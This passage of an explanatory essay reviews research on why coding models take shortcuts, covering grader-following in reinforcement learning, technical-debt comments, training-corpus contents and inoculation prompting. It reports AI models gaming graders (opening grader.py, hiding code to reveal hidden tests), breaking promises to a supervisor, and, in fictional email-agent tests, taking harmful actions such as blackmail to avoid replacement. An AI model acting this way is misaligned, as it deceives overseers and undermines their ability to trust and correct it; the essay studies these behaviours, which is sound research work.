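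The trend was strong in two of the four main sets of tasks, short Python problems and one agent task, but mixed in the other two. One of the mixed sets, a collection of programming exercises for agents, is probably the closest to everyday agent work. The main results also average the three styles, so they don't show how much of the change came from error handling. The researchers chose styles with no right answer, so they measured whose preference the models followed, not whether the code suited its situation.

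The team found a larger effect when the conflict involved honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks over honesty, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty over finished tasks. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

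Models trained to cheat on tests also followed the grader more. The average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another open model. Training on a narrow form of cheating can therefore strengthen a broader tendency to follow the grader, though by very different amounts in different models.

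Højmark and colleagues also measured more direct signs of the behaviour in the o3 checkpoints. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In up to a third of runs on such tasks, they searched for the grader or opened it. One model found `grader.py`, saw that it checked for a certain way of parsing text, and added that pattern to a program that had no use for it. A later reader of the program would have no way to tell that the pattern was there only to satisfy the grader.

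These rates come from tasks built to bring out the behaviour, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. But the behaviour is not limited to experimental checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In its trial submissions, the model hid code that would reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

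*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports a similar pattern in four games with built-in loopholes. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes for reward without being told to. The games were not specific to programming, so the results support the general mechanism more than any claim about code.

Reasoning about the grader may spread because it works in many tasks, while most tricks work in only a few. Suppose that a trick for one kind of task starts out 100 times as common as reasoning about the grader, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of each approach that works by 1.2. After 60 rounds on that kind of task, the trick is still 100 times as common, because both have grown equally. If the 60 rounds are instead split evenly among ten kinds of task, the trick is reinforced in only six rounds, while reasoning about the grader is reinforced in all 60 and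 ends up about 190 times as common as the trick.

This example overstates how much a lesson from one kind of task carries over to the others, because it assumes the lesson carries over completely. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, explores the same idea with a toy mathematical model. In that model, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it was very unlikely at the start, as long as the training tasks are varied enough. If something like this holds for real models, adding more kinds of coding tasks wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, because a model that predicts its grader well would score highly on the new tasks too.

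### What reward training has to start from

One reply is that reward training can only strengthen habits a model already shows. If a model never adds a catch-all handler, the grader cannot reward one. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a model's state before reinforcement learning influences what the training reinforces.

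The corpus would still matter a great deal, because it supplies the habits that the grader selects from. Fixed sleeps and catch-all error handlers are both common in published code. In the earlier example, handlers started out in 20% of attempts and became dominant within ten rounds. A habit that started in one attempt in 10,000 would need about 50 rounds to appear in half of attempts, and would have only about a 10% chance of appearing at all in 1,000 attempts.

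A habit has to exist before reward training can strengthen it, but it doesn't have to be common. *Physics of RL* suggests that varied training can make up for a very low starting rate. How common a shortcut is in published code could therefore be a poor guide to how often an agent uses it. Removing most examples from the corpus might only delay the habit if the grader still rewards the shortcut.

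The influence of the corpus should be clearest where a coding habit doesn't affect the reward. If no test includes a malformed row, code that skips validation earns the same reward as code that validates, so the reward doesn't push the model away from the 34% it learned in pretraining. Outdated function calls are a real example of a habit that tests often miss, because many of these functions still work.

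da Mota (2026), in *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, gave the same request to three tools that build whole web applications, and repeated it three times with each. In the applications from one tool, Lovable, 204 of the 390 issues were uses of outdated functions or other outdated features. Da Mota attributes this to older code in the training data.

That explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. The other two tools showed no such concentration, although their models presumably also learned from old code. One of Lovable's three applications had only 59 issues, while the other two had 164 and 167. Lovable's starting template could also have contributed.

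A better test would compare copies of one model saved before, during and after reinforcement learning. Researchers could ask each copy to write the same function in places where a catch-all error handler is right and in places where it is wrong. If the model already put handlers in the wrong places before reinforcement learning, the cause would have to lie in the corpus or in fine-tuning. If it started doing so only during reinforcement learning, the grader would be the more likely cause. The o3 checkpoints would suit this test, but Højmark and colleagues used them to measure whose preferences the model followed, not whether it put error handlers in the right places.

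## How often the reason for a shortcut is written down and reaches the training data

The view that models learn an average habit is right only if the reasons for shortcuts are missing from the training data. They may be missing because programmers didn't write them down, or because the people who built the training set didn't collect the texts that contain them.

### How often developers admit a shortcut

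Early studies found SATD in 2.4% to 31% of source files. Before running the code-completion tests described earlier, Witte did a much larger count, using a text-mining tool to search 5.17 million Java files from a collection called The Heap. The tool found 914,347 SATD comments in 8.34% of the files. That is an average of 1.26 comments per thousand lines of code, though one file contained 2,230.

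Counts on this scale need checking by hand. The tool at first mislabeled another 215,879 comments as SATD. Nearly all were copies of one sentence that Randoop, a test generator, had inserted above each check it wrote, more than 210,000 times in 17 files. The Heap is also not a typical training set, because it leaves out files that appear in public training data so that researchers can use it for fair tests.

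Counting comments in current files misses those that developers have already deleted. Sheikhaei and colleagues traced self-admitted technical debt (SATD) comments through the full main-branch history of thousands of repositories. They found 2.67 million SATD comments in Java projects and 1.85 million removals, which suggests that developers eventually delete about two thirds of them. The proportion for Python was similar.

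Developers sometimes delete the comment without fixing the code. When the team checked 100 Python cases by hand, only 45 of the changes had dealt with the problem the comment described. In some of the others, the shortcut probably stayed in the code without a comment to mark it.

These counts can't show what share of shortcuts developers admit, because nobody counted the shortcuts without a comment.

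### What a TODO leaves out

One of Witte's examples of SATD, "TODO: implement proper login for admin users", includes what is missing but not why the program could do without it. Another does include the reason for a workaround, which is to make sure a directory stream always closes.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes a Good TODO Comment?*, graded 2,863 TODOs from 53 popular Java projects by hand. About 60% named a task, and the rest were notices that only drew attention to a problem. To count as good, a task had to be clear enough to act on, and a notice had to describe what was happening and what might need attention. They rated 46.94% of the TODOs as poor, including "TODO remove me" and "TODO ewwww".

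The other 53% are informative, but mainly about what to do next. Wang and colleagues counted a justification in a TODO's favor but didn't require one. "TODO: Refactor this function to reduce its complexity" counts as good, although it doesn't explain why the function became complex or whether that matters. "TODO reenable after the upgrade" counts as poor, even though it names the event the developer is waiting for. They don't report how many TODOs give a reason for the shortcut, and the share could be well below half.

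A few comments give the facts a model would need to tell when the code is safe to copy. One in the sample warns that the code assumes Maven, a build tool, is running from the plugin's own directory, and that this may not be true.

The quality of TODOs varies widely between projects. Among the ten projects with the most TODOs, the share of good ones ranged from 38% in Mockito, a testing library, to 82% in ExoPlayer, a media player. Some projects reject code that contains TODOs, and some developers prefer not to show them in public. In these cases, the author may delete the TODO that identified a shortcut before the code reaches GitHub.

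Wang and colleagues also graded a TODO as poor if it contained only a link to an issue, because issues can move or disappear. Even if the link still works, a model trained only on the file doesn't get the issue's contents.

Developers are also more likely to remove vague TODOs without fixing the problem. Of the TODOs they removed, 29% of the poor ones were still unresolved, compared with 6% of the good ones.

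### Where developers record their reasons

Sun and colleagues looked for the reasons behind 63 code changes in five open-source Java projects. Two annotators read 2,602 sentences from the commit messages, discussions and comments linked to them, and found 253 that expressed some rationale.

| Where the text appears | Items with any rationale | Share of the 253 rationale sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 42 of 49 | 36.4% |
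| Commit messages | 61 of 63 | 31.6% |
| Issues | 18 of 24 | 23.7% |
| Descriptions above methods | 6 of 16 | 3.2% |
| Code reviews | 2 of 14 | 2.4% |
| Descriptions above classes | 3 of 57 | 1.6% |
| Inline code comments | 3 of 68 | 1.2% |

Only the inline comments and the descriptions above methods and classes are in the code files. Together they contain 15 of the 253 sentences, or about 6%.

The figure of 3 in 68 (4.4%) for inline comments counts sets of comments from the changed parts of the code, not single comments. The annotators were looking for the reasons behind one particular change, so a comment that explained an older shortcut in the same function did not count. Although the figure doesn't measure how many comments explain something, it does suggest that programmers seldom give the reason for a change in a comment.

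"Rationale" is also a broad term here, because it includes the goal of a change. The need behind the change is more useful for judging when to do the same, but Sun and colleagues found it for only 34 of the 63 changes, and in the commit message for only 10. They found rejected alternatives for nine changes, always in issues, pull requests or code reviews. Such discussions can show that a programmer who took a shortcut knew a more thorough method and chose not to use it.

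The annotators found no rationale for one change, a commit to the testing framework JUnit 4 that only added TODO-style comments. Its message was empty and nobody had discussed it.

These percentages are rough because they come from only 63 changes. The sample was drawn from a dataset that other researchers had built to cover different styles of commit message, so it isn't a random selection of commits. The team also left out unusually large changes and did not search chats or mailing lists, where some of the missing reasons may be.

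Code reviewers can ask for reasons, but they often don't give reasons for their own requests. In *Explaining Explanations*, Widyasari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 793 review comments from eight projects, including Android and Chromium, and found that 42% made a suggestion without explaining it. Sometimes the explanation came later in the conversation, as in one thread where the reviewer wrote "Let's remove this" and explained why only after the author asked. Someone who later reads the file won't see the deleted code or the explanation.

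### Why nearly every commit in one Linux component has a reason

A study of the Linux kernel seems to show that developers usually do record their reasons. *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel* (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2024) reports rationale in 98.9% of commits to the Out-of-Memory Killer, which ends a running program when the computer has no memory left.

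This is consistent with the 4.4% for comments, because it covers commit messages instead. In the five Java projects, 96.8% of commit messages contained some rationale, almost the same as the Linux figure. Both studies suggest that programmers explain changes in commit messages far more often than in comments.

Both figures also depend on a generous definition of rationale. Dhaouadi and her co-authors counted words such as "fix" and "cleanup" as implying a reason, so "Unify it." counted as rationale. If the shop's programmer had committed the two-second sleep with the message "Fix import", that would have counted too. When the three annotators could not agree on a sentence, they kept every label any of them had proposed. Only 10 of the 63 Java commit messages (16%) meet the stricter test of stating why the change was necessary.

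Project norms also affect how often developers write down their reasons. The kernel's guidelines encourage developers to explain why they made a change and what effects it has. The researchers chose this component because they expected good explanations there, and thought that if reasons were missing even there, they would be hard to find anywhere.

Some of the commit messages explain the reason very well. One commit gives the Out-of-Memory Killer its own limit on how often it can write to the system log, although the kernel already had a shared limit. The message explains that the killer's messages should not be restricted because another part of the kernel floods the log. Without that explanation, a reader might well think the second limit was redundant and remove it.

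In later work on the CoMRAT tool, Dhaouadi and colleagues reported figures of 84.9% to 94.3% for four more kernel modules. Classifiers trained on the earlier labels did the labelling this time, so they presumably apply the same generous definition. All five modules belong to a project that asks for explanations, so their figures are weak evidence about an ordinary GitHub repository.

The same paper reports that Tian and colleagues studied five open-source projects and concluded that a good commit message should summarise what changed and describe why the change was necessary. It also describes how Li and Ahmed later considered the pages that messages link to, since a short message can be adequate if it links to a full explanation. *PR4Code* (2026), a dataset of pull requests, counts the web links and issue numbers in each commit message. These counts help researchers separate messages with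 no references, which can be read on their own, from those that may make sense only alongside the text they refer to.

None of these studies measures the share of justified shortcuts that have a written reason beside them, which is the figure that matters most for the earlier calculation. To measure it, researchers would have to collect shortcuts, establish which were justified, and look for a written reason beside each one. No study seems to have done this. If the share is anywhere near the 4.4% for comments, a missing comment gives a model almost no evidence about whether a shortcut was justified.

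### Where a reason gets lost

The programmer who added the two-second sleep to the import script knows that the supplier's API reports the export as ready too early, but may never write this down. Sun and colleagues searched six kinds of text and found no stated need for 29 of the 63 changes they studied.

If the author does write it down, the most likely place is an issue or a pull request. Whether a model can learn from it then depends on what the builders of the training set collect. The counts from the Java projects give a rough idea of how much each kind of text adds:

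| Text in the training set | Sentences that state a need (of 86) | Sentences that discuss rejected alternatives (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Code files with their comments | 5 (6%) | 0 |
| Also commit messages | 19 (22%) | 0 |
| Also pull requests and code reviews | 47 (55%) | 8 (40%) |
| Also issues | 86 (100%) | 20 (100%) |

These percentages cover only the reasons that the annotators found, so even the last row leaves out reasons that programmers never recorded. They also come from ordinary code changes, few of which may have been shortcuts. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a training set of only code files misses most of the reasons that programmers publish.

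Even when the training data includes the reason for a shortcut, a model may not be able to connect it to the code. Suppose the import script and the issue about bug 812 appear as separate documents. A model might learn to associate them if the script includes the bug number, but a script with only a "TODO" comment contains nothing that identifies the issue.

A model that predicts from left to right can use a reason to predict code only if the reason comes before the code. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) describes a training set built from 16.4 million pull requests. Each example contains the title and description, then the original code and the edits, then the comments. The model can therefore use an explanation in the description to predict the edits, but a reviewer's explanation in the comments can only teach it what reviewers tend to write after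 such edits.

Cleaning a dataset can also remove reasons that its builders had collected. *CoRaCMG* (2025), which describes a tool that writes commit messages, uses a dataset of commits from Apache projects. The dataset's builders kept only the first line of each message and deleted references to pull requests. Suppose the shop's commit message began "Wait two seconds before reading the export" and explained the supplier's bug in the next paragraph. The dataset would include the decision to wait but not the reason for it. If the first line had named the pull request, that reference would be deleted too.

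Short, uniform messages suit a tool that has to write them, so the choice is reasonable for that purpose. Other teams also had good reasons for similar steps, such as Improta and colleagues' removal of inline comments. But each step makes the data less useful for learning when a shortcut is appropriate.

### What open code collections keep

The Stack, the best-documented open collection of code, began as a project of BigCode, a research collaboration led by ServiceNow and Hugging Face. All three of its versions keep the comments in source files, so a reason that a programmer wrote in a file has a good chance of surviving. The versions differ more in what they include besides the source files.

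| | Training data based on the first version | Training data based on the second version | The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in code files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commit messages | In a separate set of commits | No separate set | No |
| Issues | Yes, separately | Yes, separately | No |
| Pull requests | Discussions, among the issues | Yes, with the code they changed | No |

*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model that used some of a dataset based on the first version of BigCode's *The Stack*. It lists the full dataset as 783 GB of code, 54 GB of issues, 32 GB of commits and 13 GB of notebooks, so issues and commits made up about a tenth of the total. *The Stack*'s page lets developers withdraw their commits and issues as well as their repositories.

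The second version, described in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024), takes source files from Software Heritage, a public code archive. The archive stores a commit message with every saved revision, as slides by Zacchiroli (2026) show, but Lozhkov and colleagues extracted only the files from the latest revision of each repository's main branch. The reasons in older commit messages did not come with the files.

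The team collected issues and pull requests separately and trained its StarCoder2 models on them too. Its cleaning rules removed some text that was likely to contain reasons for shortcuts. One rule deleted issues with a message shorter than 200 characters. An issue consisting only of "The API reports the export as ready about a second too early" would have been deleted, even though it fully explains the sleep. Another rule cut the middle out of very long comments.

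The team kept plain-text files only if they had certain names, such as "readme", "notes" and "todo", or had "requirement" in the name. These rules would have removed a file called `gateway.txt` that explained why the parser needs no checks. They remove a lot of junk, but there is no evidence on how many useful explanations they also remove.

The newest version, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, is much larger but narrower in scope. Its training set has about 4.9 trillion tokens from 173 million repositories, as they stood in August 2025. Hugging Face downloaded one snapshot of each repository, without its history, and did not include issues, pull requests or separate collections of documentation. Each entry lists how many commits the repository had (74 in one sample entry, a small training project with 15 files), but the dataset contains none of the commit messages.

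The third version keeps each repository's files together, which helps when the reason for a shortcut is in a neighbouring file but not when it is only in an issue.

Removing duplicates can also discard an explanation. When several files overlap by an estimated 70% or more, the training set includes only one, preferably the copy from the repository with the most stars. If two copies of a long file differ only in a comment explaining a shortcut, the comment can be lost because the copy without it is in the repository with more stars.

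A newer problem is that some code has no human reason behind it. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article about the release, points out that a 2025 crawl of GitHub includes a substantial amount of code that AI models wrote or helped write. If a model added a shortcut out of habit and nobody questioned it, there was never a justification to record.

Other training sets keep much more of the surrounding text. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a training set that includes 74 million commits with their messages, about 100 billion tokens in all. In each example, the model receives the commit message, the repository's README file, a list of its folders and five relevant files, and must predict which files change and how. Any reason in the message therefore comes before the code it explains. The commits came from 140,000 repositories with at least 100 stars and 100 commits each, where developers may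 write better messages than average.

This is a clear exception to the claim that code reaches models without its history. But commit messages more often state what a change was meant to achieve than why it was necessary. If Seed-Coder's repositories resemble the five Java projects, only about one message in six would include the second kind of explanation.

The other examples are smaller. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* uses the histories of 6,550 repositories to train a model to predict commit messages as well as code. The median history has only three commits. *Every Sample Matters* (2025) trains a model on 1.1 million pull requests from 2015 to 2018, after excluding those with more than three original files.

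Outsiders cannot check any of this for the most widely used models. Lozhkov and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Google had not disclosed how they developed GPT-4 and Gemini. The developers of Code Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Coder had let anyone download their models but had not published the training data. A company may have trained its models on far more commit messages and discussions than the open collections contain. It could also use its own internal code, with the reviews, design documents and chats in which its programmers explained their shortcuts.

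## Whether attaching a reason to a shortcut changes what a model learns

Omitting the reasons for shortcuts matters only if including them would change what a model learns. Researchers can test this without knowing why real programmers took their shortcuts. They train two models on the same flawed answers, with an explanation added to the prompts for only one model, and compare the models' habits. If flawed code does the same harm whatever the reason for it, the two models should behave alike.

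### Hard-coded answers with and without an instruction

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on code in *Inoculation Prompting*. They took short Python problems, each with one visible test, and replaced the solutions with functions that return the value the test checks for. One problem is to find the smallest prime divisor of a number, and its test checks that the answer for 10 is 2. The training answer returns 2 for every input.

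The team fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, a base model that had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions, on these answers. In one version of the data, the prompt contained only the problem and its visible test. Another version added an instruction to write code that works on the visible test and fails on everything else. After training, the team removed that instruction, gave the models new problems and ran each solution on the visible test and two hidden ones. They counted a solution as correct if it passed all three tests and as a hack if it passed only the visible one.

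The models trained with an instruction to hard-code answers hacked less and solved more problems than the model trained without one. Wichers and colleagues plot these rates without giving exact numbers, but the order is clear. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems after training than before, even though every training answer was hard-coded. They attribute this gain to the fact that even hard-coded answers teach a base model to follow requests and write valid code.

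Any change of prompt between training and testing might have had this effect, so the team also tried four unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C# and a request to follow Python's style guide. These worked much worse. Asking for a general solution only at test time also did worse than all four prompts that asked for hard-coding.

In another run, half the training answers were correct but still came with the instruction to hard-code, which did not match them. The model still did better than before training. When all the answers were correct, the hack rate stayed below 10% with or without the instruction. The team repeated the main experiment on Mixtral, which already followed instructions, and the trained model was only slightly better than the original.

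These results count against the strictest form of the view that flawed code causes a model's habits, because the same hard-coded answers produced different habits depending on a sentence in the prompt. But that sentence described everything the answers did, and comments in real code seldom describe everything the code does. If an instruction already produces the whole training answer, the model has nothing left to learn, and an unchanged model will look like a success. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) reports this problem, among others, in an attempt to repeat the experiment. The improvement in Qwen-2-7B suggests that it did learn something, but the import script is a harder case, because a model should learn its parsing and error messages while learning not to copy its two-second sleep everywhere.

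### Less left to learn

This technique is called inoculation prompting, because requesting the bad behaviour during training protects against it later. Wichers and colleagues attribute the effect to how much the model has to change. Suppose a model hard-codes answers 5% of the time after an ordinary prompt and 90% of the time when told to. Its error on a hard-coded training answer is then 4.3 bits with the ordinary prompt and 0.15 bits with the instruction. Training changes the model to reduce that error, and because the instruction has already removed most of it, there is less pressure on the model to make hard-coding its default.

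If this is right, the prompts that best produce a behaviour before training should also best prevent a model from learning it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between these two effects in four sets of experiments. Qwen-2-7B was an exception, because some prompts prevented it from learning to hard-code even though none had made it hard-code before training. Riché and Warncke suggest that a model can also learn the link between prompt and behaviour early in training, after which training no longer requires it to learn the behaviour in general.

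A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect can be selective. The team trained GPT-4.1 on all-capitals Spanish answers to maths problems. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the prompts were about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish but not in all capitals. An explanation can therefore reduce one habit in an example while leaving much of another, as a comment about a single shortcut would need to.

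Another of their experiments shows that the effect depends on what a prompt means to the model. They first taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on answers that were both Spanish and capitalised. With the prompt "You are Bob", the model learned less Spanish, but only if it had first been taught about Bob. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. By analogy, a comment that says only "see bug 812" may have little effect on what a model learns if it has never read the bug report, while "our gateway has already rejected malformed rows" relies on ideas that most code models know.

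The explanation doesn't have to be in words. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted behaviour, attached them while the model learned its task, and removed them afterwards. On average across nine experiments, this suppressed the unwanted behaviour at least as well as prompts did, though the margins of error were wide. It also worked for behaviour that no prompt could produce, such as writing in a cipher the model didn't yet know.

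So a model may not need to understand an explanation as a justification. It may be enough that something in the training context already accounts for the behaviour. This makes the experiments weaker evidence about reasons themselves, but they are still relevant to code comments. If the comment "already checked upstream" reliably comes before functions that skip validation, it can account for the missing checks whether or not the model understands why they are unnecessary.

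### Vulnerable code with and without a purpose

An experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) comes closer to supplying a reason. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the original team fine-tuned models on coding requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for vulnerabilities, and the answers didn't mention them. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on a narrow fault leads to much broader ones.

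The team also trained models on the same insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for vulnerable code and gave a legitimate purpose, such as showing it to students in a security course. The wording and purpose varied across examples. Neither these models nor models trained on secure code became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the unexplained vulnerabilities implied bad intentions, while a teacher's request gave the model an innocent explanation.

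The result shows that a model can learn different things from identical code when the surrounding text explains why the code is there. But each new prompt contained both a request for vulnerable code and a reason for wanting it, so the comparison can't show whether the reason mattered or only the request. The comparison also measured how the models answered general questions, not how often they wrote vulnerable code for ordinary users.

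The coding habit seems harder to change. Tan and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour, but the models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. Tan and colleagues think the insecure code may have persisted because the prompt described the malice but not the vulnerability. Similarly, a comment that makes a programmer look blameless may do nothing to show where a shortcut is appropriate.

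They also found that a prompt saying the model's code often contains a subtle error reduced the broad misbehaviour, while a very similarly worded prompt saying only that users often ask for code did not. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports similar results for three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Prompts that strongly called for the bad behaviour cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less and did better than placebo prompts.

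Tan and colleagues also cite a case study by Azarbal and colleagues that makes the same comparison in reverse and found that removing explanatory context from the training data increased reward hacking.

### True statements about the situation

Most of the prompts so far tell a model to misbehave, but a programmer's comment usually states a fact that makes a shortcut acceptable. Two of the other experiments by Wichers and colleagues used statements like this.

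In one experiment, a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. The user is always right in the training data, and each response opens with praise and agreement before the calculation. Gemma 2B, a small model, learned from this data to agree with users even when they were wrong, a fault known as sycophancy. The researchers then added notes to the training prompts, such as "The above solution is correct". Most notes that said the user was correct, or told the model to behave as if the user were, made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers when the notes were later removed.

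This is probably the closest match to a comment about the gateway. Agreeing at once is a shortcut that is safe because of a particular fact, which the note states. Every note was true, since the user was right in every training example. The match is imperfect because the model could have worked out the fact by doing the sum, whereas a model can't tell from the parser that a gateway exists.

The effect was also fragile, since "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, which uses a rebuilt version of the same task, reports that inoculated models rarely went on to correct the user's mistake. A model that stops agreeing hasn't necessarily learned to give the right answer. Similarly, a model trained on a hundred parsers that lack validation, each with a good explanation of why,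 would still have seen no examples of good validation.

In the other experiment, Wichers and colleagues selected restaurant reviews for training so that those mentioning ambience always had high scores and all others had low ones. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict the scores, then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern, where a model that relied on the word "ambience" would do badly. Including a sentence in the training prompts that described the pattern recovered most of the lost accuracy. A false sentence that attributed the high scores to reviews about food or shoe size did much worse.

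Describing the pattern ("Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment") also worked better than instructing the model to give those reviews higher scores. But this description states a regularity in the data without giving its cause, so it resembles "functions in this folder skip validation" more than "the gateway has already checked the input".

### Reasons taught in separate documents

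Programmers often give their reason for a shortcut in an issue or a design document, separate from the code. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues tested whether reasons taught separately can affect what a model learns from later examples.

Their simplest experiment used two specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave. Both included the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. For each specification, they trained a copy of Llama 3.1-8B on invented documents that discussed it. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

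The first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Copies trained on the documents that gave the reasons, but not on the example conversations about cheese, showed these values less strongly.

Something similar could happen with code. Suppose two projects contain the same nested loops. The developers of one explain in its documentation that its lists are always short, while the developers of the other explain that the program is a prototype. A model that had learned the first explanation might use nested loops for short lists, while one that had learned the second might use them in prototypes of any size. Li and colleagues did not test this, but their result shows that a reason can influence learning without appearing beside every example.

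They also tested models acting as a company's email agent. In these fictional scenarios, the agent discovers that the company may replace it and can do something harmful to prevent it. The table gives the share of cases in which the models misbehaved.

| Model | Starting rate | After examples with written reasoning | After explanatory documents and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
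| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The advantage took 41 million tokens of documents explaining one specification, and few projects explain their shortcuts at such length. Qwen3-32B also did about as well without the documents when it had enough training examples with written reasoning.

Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one added more detailed rules until it was as long as the explained version. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations were better at preventing models from twisting a rule to justify something harmful. In Qwen2.5-32B, this fault fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with more rules. For code, a precise rule such as "use this loop only for lists under 100 items" might therefore provide some of the benefit of a reason. The reason would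 matter more in cases that the rule's author hadn't foreseen.

### Reasons in the answers

In the inoculation experiments, the explanation is in the prompt. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put reasons in the model's answers instead. They worked with Claude Sonnet 4, which took harmful actions such as blackmail or sabotage in 22% of cases across three fictional tests.

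The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant did not take the harmful option. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers using extra instructions about values, which they removed before training. In these answers, the assistant still did the right thing but was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations. Training on the best set of these answers lowered the rate to about 3%. The team repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 examples in each set and got similar results.

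A third dataset replaced these scenarios with conversations in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the scenarios. The most important step in making the dataset was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. The misbehaviour rate was 19% without this rewriting and about 1% with it.

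Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their data supports this, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. Rewriting an answer can improve its tone, detail and judgement as well as its reasons, and they didn't test equally polished answers without reasons. The same doubt applies to the code that Xue and colleagues had a model rewrite.

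When the reasons are in an answer, the model also learns something different: how to produce the reasoning, so it can deliberate in a new situation. This works for an ethical dilemma because the prompt describes the dilemma. But a model that sees only the parser cannot discover the shop's gateway by deliberating, and may instead write the kind of false comment described earlier.

### Explanations that become triggers

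Inoculation prompting doesn't delete the unwanted behaviour. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of harmful advice under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The trained models gave misaligned answers to general questions 1.2% of the time on average without that prompt and 48.1% of the time with it.

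For code, this could be good. A model that skips validation after a true comment about a gateway, and validates otherwise, has learned what its users want. But the behaviour can also return after prompts that should not call for it. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" brought back misbehaviour in models inoculated on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues got the same effect with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which did not affect the original model or one trained on secure code.

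They also retested the models trained on vulnerable code written for teaching. Versions of GPT-4.1 trained this way gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the team put the same questions inside a request about preparing class materials, the rate of misaligned answers averaged 7.1%, even though the request said to include no intentional errors. The rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed no clear effect, with a rate of 0.3%.

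The models may respond to the topic of a prompt more than to its meaning. Kwon and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would bring the behaviour back, using either the similarity of a prompt's text to the training prompt or the similarity of the model's internal states after reading the two. For misaligned answers in the 7B model, internal similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the strength of the effect, compared with 0.67 for text similarity. Two prompts can therefore look different to a person and still put the model in a similar state.

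A code model could make the same mistake with comments. After training on many parsers that skip validation and carry the comment "input already checked upstream", it might also skip validation after "input not checked upstream", because both comments are about upstream checks. Nobody has shown this for validation, but it would be easy to test. If the corpus included both kinds of comment with matching code, telling them apart would help the model predict the code that follows.

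Training a model on its own answers instead of another model's reduces the resulting misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the wrong answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to general questions in 21.6% of cases with the training prompt present. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate fell to 11.6%, and related but harmless prompts no longer had any effect. Including written reasoning in the training answers also reduced misalignment in some experiments.

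Good habits can become tied to the prompt as well. Riché and Warncke trained a model on playful answers in French, with a prompt that asked for playfulness. The model later showed less of both traits, although they had wanted to keep the French. Some irrelevant prompts also suppressed traits, and one of them significantly reduced the broad misbehaviour on insecure code. Part of the benefit in some earlier experiments may therefore come from using any fixed prompt in training and removing it later. The size of that part varies a lot between experiments, and many of Riché and Warncke's results come from a single training run.

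They tried rewording the prompt thousands of ways so that the model couldn't depend on one phrase. This restored much of the French, but in most of their experiments it also brought back some of the unwanted behaviour. On insecure code it removed the benefit altogether. This is worrying for real comments, because programmers describe the same gateway in many ways. But the teaching requests in the Betley data also varied, and they still prevented most of the broad misbehaviour.

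### From a prompt to a code comment
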